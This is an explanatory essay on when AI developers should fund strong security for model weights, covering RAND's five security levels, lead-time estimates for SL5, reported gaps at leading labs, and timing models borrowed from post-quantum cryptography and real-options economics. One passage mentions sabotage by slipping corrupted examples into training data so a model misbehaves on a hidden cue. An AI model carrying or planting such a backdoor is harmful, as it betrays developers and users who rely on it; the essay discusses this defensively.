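# When to Invest in AI Lab Security: Long Lead Times and Uncertain Capability Forecasts

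## What strong AI security is and how long it takes to build

The companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hold files and knowledge that criminals, competitors and foreign governments want. AI security means protecting these from theft and tampering. Stopping ordinary criminals takes much the same measures that any careful technology company uses, but defending against a large state's intelligence service requires special buildings, special chips and closely vetted staff, which take years to arrange. Nobody knows when models will become valuable or dangerous enough to need that much protection. A developer that starts late may lose a model to a foreign government, but starting early means spending money and slowing its own research for a threat that hasn't arrived.

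### What a developer protects

The most obvious thing to steal is a trained AI model's weights, the very large set of numbers it consists of. Anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, concentrates on weights because they contain the result of everything expensive about training: the data, the computing and the accumulated improvements in method. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only to pay for running the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and to know its architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights.

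Nobody can undo the theft of a model. The owner may not notice it, because copying leaves the original in place, and has no way to switch off the copy or monitor what people do with it. The thief can also remove the safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. A stolen model becomes outdated because the thief gets no updates, so the loss is most serious when the model was already dangerous at the time of the theft or good enough to help build its own successor.

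Developers also hold algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods, code and research results that help in building a model, and these are harder to guard than the model's weights. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a developer can make stealing them slow and conspicuous by limiting outgoing data. An algorithmic secret may be a couple of lines of code, Thiergart noted, and an engineer can memorize a model's architecture. Limiting outgoing data would also have done little to stop a 2023 breach in which, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology.

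Training also needs protection, because an attacker may prefer to sabotage a model rather than steal it. They could, for instance, slip corrupted examples into its training data so that it misbehaves on a hidden cue. Thiergart argued that sabotage remains a threat even if a rival country has caught up and has little left to steal, and that covert, gradual sabotage could set a project back a long way before anyone found it. RAND left both secrets and sabotage out of its 2024 scale, so a company's rating on that scale mostly reflects how well it protects its weights.

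### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the type of attacker a system could probably withstand, and drew up a benchmark for each level listing the minimum measures a system would need.

| Level | Attacker that the system should stop | Independent layers of defence in RAND's benchmark |
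|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind that the top states can run more than 100 times a year | Four |
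| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Eight |

SL4 and SL5 attacks can come from the same governments, but they differ in how badly the government wants the particular target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with access that the state has built up over decades. "State-level security" thus covers two rather different goals, and a developer that needs only SL4 today may need SL5 once its models become a higher priority for some government.

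Developers' own safety policies, not RAND's scale, specify which models need which security level. They do this through capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers twelve companies' policies, lists these thresholds as a common element. For example, one version of Google DeepMind's policy paired SL2 with models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo criticised this as far too weak in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The most discussed threshold for SL5 is automated AI R&D, meaning AI systems that do, or greatly speed up, the research that produces better AI. Thiergart and colleagues name a laboratory close to fully automating that research as a primary use for their standard.

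In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist. Off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and a company would probably need help from national security agencies. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial AI chips still fell short of the requirements, and they still doubted whether a private company could vet its staff well enough.

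The experts RAND consulted agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed over details at SL3. Their disagreements about SL4 and SL5 were more fundamental. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about particular measures, especially those that would reduce productivity most. Several insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

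Experts disagree partly because the evidence is secret. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the public never learns of the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they know about. But the disagreement affects timing. If the optimists are right, a developer has little left to build after SL3. If the pessimists are right, years of building would at most make attackers spend more. The case for a long and expensive programme depends on the view between them, that SL4 and SL5 measures are both necessary and useful. RAND's benchmarks reflect that view, but they are a compromise among experts and have not been tested.

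### Where developers stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). That level of security would be enough against most criminals but not against a state such as China.

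The finding rests on only two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Other outlets, including the Israeli news site ynet (*חשש בארה"ב*, 2026), repeat the Financial Times story without independent confirmation.

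Anthropic's own account supports this, though. According to Faisal, the company's August 2026 risk report put sophisticated insiders, and states that string together previously unknown software flaws, out of scope for its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer meets the bar of protecting against them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, and describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorised people reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model falls far short of copying its weights, but under RAND's SL3 benchmark, suppliers should be as secure as the developer. The two companies seem to be at about SL3, perhaps a little under. It is less clear whether other developers do better or worse.

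### How long SL5 would take

A protection's lead time is the time from deciding on it to having it working. Published figures for SL5 range from about two to five years.

In May 2025 Thiergart said that the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads, aimed to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years, ideally sooner. In the same talk Thiergart said that the work needed to happen in one to two years and that the field was probably about three years late. The three-year target therefore reflects when Thiergart expected to need the security at least as much as how long it takes to build. By March 2026 the group was aiming for 2028 or 2029.

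Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national sprint of two to three years, coordinated by the White House, with tens of billions of dollars for secure data centres. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a forum post, gives a longer estimate, allowing five years for research and development.

In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the task force, gives a much shorter figure, a goal of activating SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. This covers only activation, which means starting to work under the strong security. Activation can be that quick only if the buildings, chips and procedures are already in place after years of preparation.

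All of these estimates are expert impressions. Nobody has measured the lead time of SL5, because nobody has finished an SL5 facility for frontier AI. Nevo writes that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against the most capable states. The estimates are also not very independent, since several come from the task force and all of them rely on the same RAND benchmark. The people making them are campaigning for the work, so they have a reason to make it sound both feasible and urgent, as "two to three years, if we start now" does.

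The shorter estimates also assume that companies and government cooperate. A company acting alone should expect to take longer, if it can reach SL5 at all. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Eighteen months later, the two best-known companies are at about SL3. Two informal assessments are weak evidence of a trend, but RAND expected cost and effort to rise steeply with each level, and nothing in the assessments suggests that ordinary improvement will bring a company to SL5 in two or three years. None of these sources gives a separate estimate for SL4. It should take less time, since Thiergart regards SL5 as the first level that requires industry and government to coordinate, but RAND warned that SL4 may also force companies to change how they set up their data centres.

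### Quick and slow protections

No single lead time describes SL5 well, because a company could implement some of the benchmark's measures this month but could not finish others by next year. RAND does not estimate how long each measure takes, but the work each one involves is enough to sort them roughly by lead time.

A company can finish security measures that take only a decision, a setting or an ordinary purchase in weeks or months. It can issue physical login keys, install software updates faster, delete stray copies of the weights and move the remaining copies onto a few monitored servers. It can also give fewer people access and pay outsiders to attempt a break-in. Most of SL1 and SL2 and part of SL3 consist of steps like these. Some SL3 measures take longer, such as writing a narrow software interface that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them, but a company can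 still do that engineering by itself.

The slow protections belong mostly to SL4 and SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues devoted the first version of their standard to them.

- Buildings. SL5 work would take place in sealed, windowless rooms that let out neither sound nor radio signals. These are slow because builders have to work the shielding into the structure as it goes up, after someone has found a site and designed the layout around it.
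- Special hardware. The standard calls for AI chips that keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the chip and can deny the surrounding computer access to their memory. Such features take chip makers years to develop, and a customer who asks after the design phase has no influence over the result.
- Vetted staff. People with the most sensitive access would go through interviews, reference checks and continuous monitoring. A company has to build that vetting operation from scratch and may need new legal authority to make it thorough, while the government's own clearance process is, in Thiergart's view, too slow for the industry to borrow.
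- Changed working habits. Near the weights, nobody could write code and run it on the spot, since every program would first need testing and a cryptographic signature. Researchers' tools and routines assume the opposite, so each team has to rebuild them and practise before the rules stop blocking ordinary work.

Strict security also slows research the most in the last of these, so developers hesitate to adopt it before they must.

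RAND generally advises organisations to get one level working well before they spend on the next. It makes an exception for a developer that has to climb several levels within a few years. That developer should start at once on the advanced measures that take a long time, alongside the basic ones. A developer reaches SL5 only when the slowest measure is finished, so spending two years on login procedures will not get it there sooner if it has yet to order the chips.

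A developer at about SL3 can therefore choose separately for each protection on the list. It can put the protection in place now and work under it, prepare for it without disrupting research (for example, by reserving a site or settling requirements with a chip maker), or wait until it knows more about when the protection will be needed.

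## Working back from an uncertain deadline

If a developer knew when it would need SL5, it could calculate when to start. The latest start is the date of need, when a given level of security must be in place, minus the lead time, which is how long the security programme takes to be finished and working. If the date of need were January 2030 and the programme took two years, the latest start would be January 2028. If it took five years, the longest published estimate, the latest start would have been January 2025.

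Nobody knows when the security will be needed, so a developer has to work from a forecast. The developer must specify which event the forecast should predict and decide how much risk of being late to accept.

### Which model sets the date

A developer needs strong security once it holds a model worth stealing, even if it hasn't released that model, because a thief can copy the weights from the company's own servers. The deadline therefore depends on the strongest model inside the company, which the public may hear about late or never.

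The gap between internal and public models now seems to be large. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but Anthropic disclosed something similar in its August 2026 risk report, which described a "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding and generating data and that the company had no plans to release (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)).

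Even a model that is released to the public exists inside the company first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because of possibly critical cybersecurity risks. On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that a broad release would follow soon (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). The weights were worth stealing during all those weeks. According to Mills, people at both companies are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, in which case release dates would not show when the security is needed.

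A developer also can't be sure it will notice when the date arrives. Anthropic said in its August report that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer detected increases in ability.

But a developer has some control over the date, since it can postpone training the model that would need the protection. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, to allow for more security. A developer that postpones training may lose ground if its rivals carry on.

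### How much risk of being late to accept

Transport economists model bad timing with two penalties. In *Optimal Departure Scheduling*, Lindsey (1995) applies one for each unit of time a commuter arrives early, to cover things like wasted time before work, and another for each unit they arrive late, to cover things like the employer's sanctions. The same two penalties work for security, except that a developer, unlike a commuter who knows when work starts, doesn't know when the security will be needed.

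Let *T* be the unknown date of need and *R* the readiness date that the developer aims for. Each month that security is ready before the need costs *c*, which includes running costs and slower research. Each month that the need comes before security is ready costs *k*, the expected damage from holding such a model without enough protection. Writing E for an average over everything the forecast considers possible, the expected cost is

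*c* × E[months early] + *k* × E[months late]

where the months early are *T* − *R* if that is positive and otherwise zero, and the months late are *R* − *T* if that is positive and otherwise zero.

To find the cheapest *R*, suppose the developer considers being ready one month later. Let *F*(*R*) be the chance that the need comes before *R*. With probability 1 − *F*(*R*) the need has not yet come, and the extra month saves *c*. With probability *F*(*R*) it has come, and the extra month costs *k*. Putting readiness off is worthwhile as long as *c* × (1 − *F*(*R*)) is larger than *k* × *F*(*R*). The two are equal, and the expected cost is lowest, when

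*F*(*R*) = *c* / (*c* + *k*)

The fraction on the right is the risk of being late that the developer should accept. As an invented example, suppose strong security costs $100 million a month in operating expenses and lost research. Without it, a state has a 2% chance each month of stealing a model, and the theft would do $20 billion of harm. Then *k* is 2% of $20 billion, or $400 million, which is four times *c*. The developer should accept a 20% chance of being late, so it should start one lead time before the date when the forecast reaches 20%.

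The best readiness date doesn't depend on how the remaining 80% of the forecast is spread over later years. It would stay the same if the forecaster spread that 80% over the next century instead of the next two decades, but it would come forward if they moved a few percentage points from the distant future into next year. The median, which forecasters usually quote, is the right date to aim for only if being a month late is as bad as being a month early. When being late is worse, the decision depends on the early tail of the forecast, the small chance that the need comes surprisingly soon.

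### A worked example

Suppose the median arrival date is six years away and the need, if it hasn't already arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year. That chance is then about 11%. The chance that the need arrives within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/6), and setting this equal to *c*/(*c* + *k*) gives a best readiness date of 6 × log₂(1 + *c*/*k*) years from now. The table gives the results for a two-year lead time.

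| Cost of a month late | Acceptable chance of being late | Best readiness date | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a month early (*k* = *c*) | 50% | In 6 years | In 4 years |
| Four times as much (*k* = 4*c*) | 20% | In about 23 months | Now |
| Nine times as much (*k* = 9*c*) | 10% | In about 11 months | About 13 months ago |

Every row uses the same forecast, but the starting date varies by five years. Two people who agree about when dangerous models will arrive can therefore disagree about whether to start now if they disagree about the costs.

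To keep the risk of being late to 10%, a developer in the last row would have had to start 13 months ago. If it starts today, it will be ready in two years, with a 21% chance of needing the protection sooner. It could try to finish faster. It could also commit to a 13-month delay for any model that would need the protection, which would bring the risk back to 10%.

Longer lead times make it much easier to justify starting now. With a two-year programme, the developer should start now if being a month late is at least 3.8 times as bad as being a month early. That threshold falls to 2.4 for a three-year programme and 1.3 for a five-year one. If the forecast is for public models, and the strongest models spend six months inside the company before release, a developer in the middle row should have started about seven months ago.

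The example favours starting early because a constant yearly chance puts a lot of probability on the first few years. Suppose another forecaster also has a median of six years but spreads the probability evenly between four and eight years from now. With *k* = 4*c*, a developer using this forecast should start in about two years and ten months instead of now. Even with *k* = 9*c*, it could wait almost two and a half years. Real forecasts differ in shape as well as median, so a developer should ask forecasters for their 10% and 20% dates.

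A constant chance also means that, when *k* = *c*, a developer that repeats the calculation every year never begins. After each year in which nothing happens, the median is still six years away and the recommended start is still four years away. In practice, developers usually learn something about the date from a quiet year. Because the rule fixes a date once, it leaves out the value of waiting, which is what a decision maker gains by delaying an irreversible purchase until more is known.

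The values of *k* and *c* are judgements. Nobody can measure the monthly chance that a state steals a model, and *k* also depends on whose losses count. A company that counts only its own lost sales will get a smaller *k*, and so start later, than a government that counts what a rival state could do with the model. *k* also rises as models become more capable, rather than staying constant. *c* differs between parts of the programme. It is lower for reserving a building site early than for making researchers work under strict rules early, which is a reason to separate preparation from activation.

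### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have faced a similarly uncertain deadline for more than a decade. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, and a sufficiently powerful one would break the public-key encryption that protects most internet connections. In the White House budget office memo *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Vought (2026) knew of no such machine but thought one was possible in the coming decade. Replacement methods, called post-quantum cryptography, already exist, but organisations need years to install them.

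Encrypted data is at risk before a quantum computer that can decrypt it exists. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2026) describes "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which an adversary records encrypted traffic today and keeps it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. Better encryption installed later does not protect traffic the adversary has already recorded.

The standard timing rule goes back to Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*. As Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, states it, an organisation should worry if

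*X* + *Y* > *Z*

where *X* is the number of years its data must stay secret, *Y* is the number of years migration takes, and *Z* is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the encryption. Take an organisation whose files must stay secret for ten years and whose migration takes five. A file that it sends on the last day before it finishes migrating must stay secret until year 15. If the machine arrives in year 12, an adversary who has been recording can read everything sent between years 2 and 5 while it is still sensitive. The latest safe start is *Z* − *Y* − *X*, which is the date of need minus the lead time, with the secrecy period subtracted as well.

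Mosca's inequality treats *Z* as a known number. Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, objects that this gives a yes-or-no answer from a single estimate when experts are far from certain. In a 2025 survey that Shaw uses, 26 experts put the chance of a quantum computer able to break current public-key encryption at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) defends the inequality by arguing that any significant chance of a break within the secrecy period justifies migrating, so nobody needs to know *Z*, but this leaves open how large a chance is significant.

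*GAUGE* (2026), a paper on measuring cryptographic security, comes closer to an answer. It shows that the best policy is to migrate once the probability of the machine's arrival passes a threshold, and that this reduces to Mosca's inequality when the dates are certain. With a 2035 deadline and a three-year migration window, it puts the chance of exposure at about 18% for data that must stay secret for five years and about 83% for data that must stay secret for 30. By the *c*/(*c* + *k*) rule, accepting 18% makes sense if being late is about four and a half times as bad as being early. The same deadline can't also suit the 30-year data, because accepting 83% makes sense only if being *early* is about five times as bad as being late, which is hard to believe of anyone guarding 30-year secrets.

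The survey also shows how little forecasters may know about the early years of a forecast, which matter most. Shaw drew two curves through the experts' answers, with medians of about 10 and 15 years. The faster curve reaches a 10% probability in a little under three years and the slower one in about five and a half. But the experts gave probabilities only for 10 and 15 years, so the early part of each curve comes from its assumed shape. A developer that relies on published AI medians will also have to assume the shape of the early part.

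### The deadlines now in force

An executive order of 22 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) sets deadlines for the US government's most important civilian systems. Vought's memo, issued two days later, divides the work into phases and gives the remaining systems until 2035. Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography* lists separate deadlines for national security systems. Cloudflare has set itself an earlier deadline, and so has Google in *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*.

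| Who | What they must finish | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies, high-value and high-impact systems | Setting up encryption keys with post-quantum methods | End of 2030 |
| The same systems | Post-quantum digital signatures | End of 2031 |
| US civilian agencies, remaining systems | Full migration | 2035 |
| US national security systems | Post-quantum methods in all new purchases | From 2027 |
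| US national security systems | Full migration | 2035 |
| Google | Its own migration | 2029 |
| Cloudflare | All products, including authentication | 2029 |

The order also tells regulators to propose a rule that would set a deadline of the end of 2030 for government contractors. In October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on which systems agencies should move first (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

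The companies chose 2029 after the forecast suddenly changed. Around the end of March 2026, two research groups published much lower estimates of the computing needed to break a common form of encryption. According to Cloudflare, this moved the expected date significantly earlier than the usual 2035 or later. Valsorda had been drafting an article that advised engineers to take their time over digital signatures, but dropped the advice because 2029 left no time for that (*A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, 2026). Cloudflare had started preparing in 2019 and in 2022 had turned on post-quantum encryption for all the websites it serves, so it only had to speed up the later part of its programme.

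Valsorda argues that engineers should hurry unless they are sure the machine will *not* exist by 2030. Even if it will most likely never exist in their lifetimes, Valsorda says, users need more than a better-than-even chance of being secure. The argument is sound when *k* is far larger than *c*. On its own, it would justify almost any precaution against almost any threat, because the cost of acting early barely figures in it.

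### Where the comparison with AI fails

Preparing early is much less disruptive in cryptography. Cloudflare turned on post-quantum encryption by default at no extra charge, and more than 65% of the human traffic it handles now uses it. Most of those users presumably noticed nothing, whereas SL5 would change how researchers work every day. Even if a small chance of needing protection early easily justifies new encryption, it might not justify SL5, especially the parts that slow research.

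An agency migrating its cryptography today can also install a finished standard, because NIST has already spent ten years choosing and testing the new methods. A developer starting on SL5 has to help invent some of what it needs, so its lead time is much less certain. Mosca warned that rushing even a cryptographic migration is expensive and disruptive and leaves vulnerable systems behind. Rushing a programme that still depends on new chips and buildings would probably have worse results.

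Another difference is that a thief with enough computing power can run stolen weights the same day, while recorded traffic is useless until a quantum computer can decrypt it. *A Formal Basis for Quantum Cryptographic Exposure Measurement under HNDL Threat* (2026) gives examples of how long stolen data stays useful, from days for a stock tip to decades for a trade secret. A model's weights are probably closer to the short end of that range, because leading models are soon outdated. *X* is therefore small for most weights, and Mosca's inequality would overstate the urgency if a developer set *X* to the decades that governments use for state secrets. The exception is a model that is already dangerous when someone steals it.

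Finally, an AI developer can delay its own next model, as Anthropic did, whereas a bank or government agency can't delay a foreign quantum computer. A developer that has missed the latest start date for its security work can therefore still be ready in time.

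## The value of waiting before an irreversible purchase

The *c*/(*c* + *k*) rule sets a readiness date using only today's forecast. A developer that hasn't signed any contracts can instead watch how fast models improve for another year, then buy the security if they improve quickly and keep its money if they don't. Economists call this right to buy later a real option, after the financial options that give traders the right, but not the obligation, to buy shares at a set price.

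Pindyck, in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that the right to delay is valuable for most investments because the buyer cannot get the money back and can learn more before spending it. Delay is valuable only if waiting also brings new information. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, pointed out that uncertainty does not affect the decision to invest now if it is unlikely to shrink soon.

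Spending on strong AI security is mostly irreversible. Few other tenants would pay the full cost of a sealed, windowless building, and a developer cannot recover the months its researchers lose to stricter rules. Waiting also gives the developer more information, because news about AI capabilities arrives every few weeks.

### Buying now or waiting a year

Suppose strong security costs 100 and a dangerous capability arrives with probability 0.3. If it arrives, security prevents a loss of 500. If it doesn't, security prevents nothing. On average, buying now is worth

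0.3 × 500 − 100 = 50

This is more than zero, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours buying. But suppose the developer will find out within a year whether the capability is coming, and can still finish the security in time if it is. A developer that waits pays only if it needs the security, so waiting is worth

0.3 × (500 − 100) = 120

The value of waiting is the difference, 70. All of it comes from the 0.7 probability that the capability doesn't arrive, in which case the developer saves the 100 it would have wasted.

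Bernanke's general rule for such choices is to invest now only if delay costs more than the probability that the investment will turn out to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. Here that product is 0.7 × 100 = 70 and delay costs nothing, so the developer should wait.

### The bad news principle

If the loss were 5,000 instead of 500, buying now would be worth 1,400 and waiting would be worth 1,470. The difference is still 70, so a loss ten times as large gives the developer no extra reason to buy now.

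This is an instance of what economists call the bad news principle (Bernanke 1983). *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz 2004) explains that the decision to invest now depends on how bad the bad news might be, not on how good the good news might be. An investor who waits still collects the gains if good news comes, so those gains cancel out when comparing investing now with waiting.

The labels are confusing when the purchase is security. For the buyer, "bad news" means that dangerous models aren't coming and the money was wasted, while "good news" means that they are coming. Under the principle, the timing therefore depends on the chance and cost of a false alarm and does not depend on the size of the disaster.

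Maoz shows that a regulation that only reduces very high profits, such as a price ceiling, may not change the point at which firms invest. Something similar should hold for AI security laws. Making developers liable for ten times as much damage wouldn't hurry a company that was sure it could wait safely.

The loss drops out of the calculation only because the developer in the example always learns the truth and always finishes in time. The table covers cases where these and other conditions differ.

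| Case | Buying now | Waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 120 |
| Loss of 5,000 | 1,400 | 1,470 |
| Developer can resell unneeded security for 60 | 92 | 120 |
| 10% chance that the loss happens during the wait | 50 | 70 |
| The same, with a loss of 5,000 | 1,400 | 970 |
| After a year, the developer has only a test that is right 85% of the time | 50 | 91.5 |
| The same, with a loss of 5,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

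If a theft might happen during the wait, whether to buy now depends heavily on the size of the loss. The table assumes that the developer still buys the security afterwards, to protect later models. Buying now is better only if the chance of theft during the wait is above 14% for a loss of 500, or above 1.4% for a loss of 5,000.

An unreliable test also weakens the case for waiting. With a loss of 5,000, even a reassuring result would leave a 7% chance of danger, or an expected loss of about 350, well above the price of the security. The developer would buy the security whatever the test showed, so it has no reason to wait for the result. Real tests may be right less than 85% of the time, given the trouble Anthropic had in assessing Model 2.

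A developer should also be more willing to buy early if it can sell or reuse what it buys, because a mistaken purchase would then lose it less money. It could probably sell or reuse a building site, but probably not a room full of shielding.

Waiting can also be worthwhile when the buyer is sure to need something but doesn't know which kind. In Bernanke's main example, an energy cartel has just formed, and firms must choose between machines that use a lot of energy and machines that use little. Either kind would earn a profit whatever happened to the cartel, and idle money earns nothing. Yet for a time the firms buy neither, because they would regret the wrong choice. A developer unsure whether it will need SL4 or SL5 has a similar reason to put off constructing a building that suits only one.

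### How large a margin to demand

In these examples a single year settles the question. Usually the news keeps coming, and an investor who waits for certainty will wait for ever. McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), studied a project whose value keeps rising and falling at random, and Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) became the standard textbook on such problems. The investor should buy when the value of the project exceeds its cost by a large enough margin. In the simplest version, the value must reach

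*β* / (*β* − 1)

times the cost, where *β* is the solution greater than 1 of the equation

½*σ*²*β*(*β* − 1) + *μβ* − *r* = 0

Here *σ* measures how much the value fluctuates in a year, *μ* is its average growth rate and *r* is the interest rate at which the investor discounts the future. If the interest rate is 4%, average growth is zero and the value fluctuates by 10% a year, the investor should wait until the project is worth 1.4 times its cost. The multiple rises to 2 with fluctuations of 20%, and to 3.7 with 40%.

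Estimates of the value of AI security probably fluctuate by more than 40% a year, since a single new model can change people's forecasts by years. Applied literally, the formula would have a developer wait until the expected benefits were many times the cost, but it assumes that the value moves in small steps, so the investor can see it approaching the threshold and act on the day it gets there. The need for security could instead jump past the threshold suddenly, after one training run or one theft.

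Some evidence suggests that ordinary firms behave as the theory predicts. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, a study of US manufacturers, found that greater uncertainty was associated with less investment, and that irreversibility could explain this. But firms may still hesitate too much or too little.

### Letting attackers show where to spend

A company buying security often doesn't know which of many possible attacks will come. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn argued in 2003 that it can therefore be rational to spend part of the budget at once and hold back the rest until breaches show where it is needed. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) goes through the example from the original argument again.

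A hypothetical company has $2.5 million to spend on security in a year. It spends $1.5 million on basics such as firewalls and staff training, and has to decide whether to spend the other $1 million on outside consultants. The consultants would save it either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and the company will learn which from the first month's breaches. Hiring them immediately has an expected gain of $440,000, compared with $600,000 for waiting a month and hiring them only if the savings are high.

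Bernanke's rule gives the same answer. Waiting costs the company one month of expected savings, $120,000. But hiring now has an even chance of being a $560,000 mistake, which is the fee minus 11 months of low savings. The expected loss from that mistake is $280,000, which exceeds the cost of waiting by $160,000, the same as the gap between the two plans.

The company could instead learn from other firms' breaches. If shared reports let it predict the savings with 85% accuracy, acting on them immediately has an expected gain of $646,000, slightly more than waiting for its own breaches. The reports have to be more than 72% accurate for this to work. For AI developers, the best reports would probably come from intelligence agencies, and if an agency shared what it knew, developers would have less reason to wait.

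Real companies do seem to hold back security spending. Gordon and colleagues studied four companies that had suffered well-publicised breaches and found that they greatly increased their security spending right after. The retailer Target, for example, sped up a planned $100 million investment in chip-based payment cards and card readers. But a company that had simply neglected security would also spend more after a breach, so the pattern doesn't show that waiting was wise.

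Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled a contest between an attacker and a defender that holds money back. The defender has an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 kinds of attack, each with its own defence. It knows roughly, but not exactly, how much each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the exact costs, picks the cheapest attack the defender hasn't blocked, and goes ahead only if it is profitable. Each successful attack costs the defender $25,000.

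Böhme and Moore compared a defender that must buy all its defences at the start with one that can add more after each round. The return in the table is the net gain as a percentage of security spending.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Buying | Defences at the start | Rounds with a successful attack | Return on spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All at the start | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| None | In rounds | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
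| Moderate | All at the start | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% |
| Moderate | In rounds | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| High | All at the start | 0 | 100% | None |
| High | In rounds | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| Very high | All at the start | 0 | 100% | None |
| Very high | In rounds | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

At moderate uncertainty, the defender that can react starts with 9 defences instead of 12. It suffers more than twice as many attacks but gets a much better return, because it doesn't pay to block attacks that nobody would have tried. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are a side effect of sensible spending rather than a sign of incompetence.

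When uncertainty is high, though, being able to wait leads to more security. A defender that must choose all its defences at the start has so little idea where to spend that it buys none, while one that can add defences later buys seven. A developer that thinks of SL5 as a single enormous purchase might give up in the same way.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proves that a defender who only reacts can do almost as well as one who plans ahead. The defender has a fixed budget to divide among the routes into a system, and spending more on a route makes it more expensive to attack. In each round, the attacker sees how the defender has divided the budget and chooses which routes to use. The defender then sees which routes the attacker used and moves some money towards them.

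The reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the routes or what the attacker wants. But over many rounds, the attacker's average profit becomes at most slightly higher than it would have been against the best fixed defence chosen with full knowledge of the system. The reactive defender can do better than a planner who has guessed wrong about the attacker's aims. If a system has 20 equally exposed servers and only one holds anything valuable, a planner who doesn't know which one must spread the budget over all 20, while the reactive defender finds out by watching where the attacker goes.

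The guarantee is useful only after many attacks. For a system with 25 equally exposed routes, Barth and colleagues' formula puts the limit on the attacker's extra profit per round at about 1.3% of the defender's budget after 10,000 attacks and about 17% after 100. After a single attack, the limit is more than five times the whole budget, so the guarantee is worthless.

### Waiting for better protection

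A company that waits may also find something better to buy. Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags (2018), in *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment*, criticise earlier work by Gordon and others for leaving this out. In their model, a firm earns a steady income from a project while the cost of attacks on it rises and falls at random. The firm has to decide when the attacks cost so much that it should stop.

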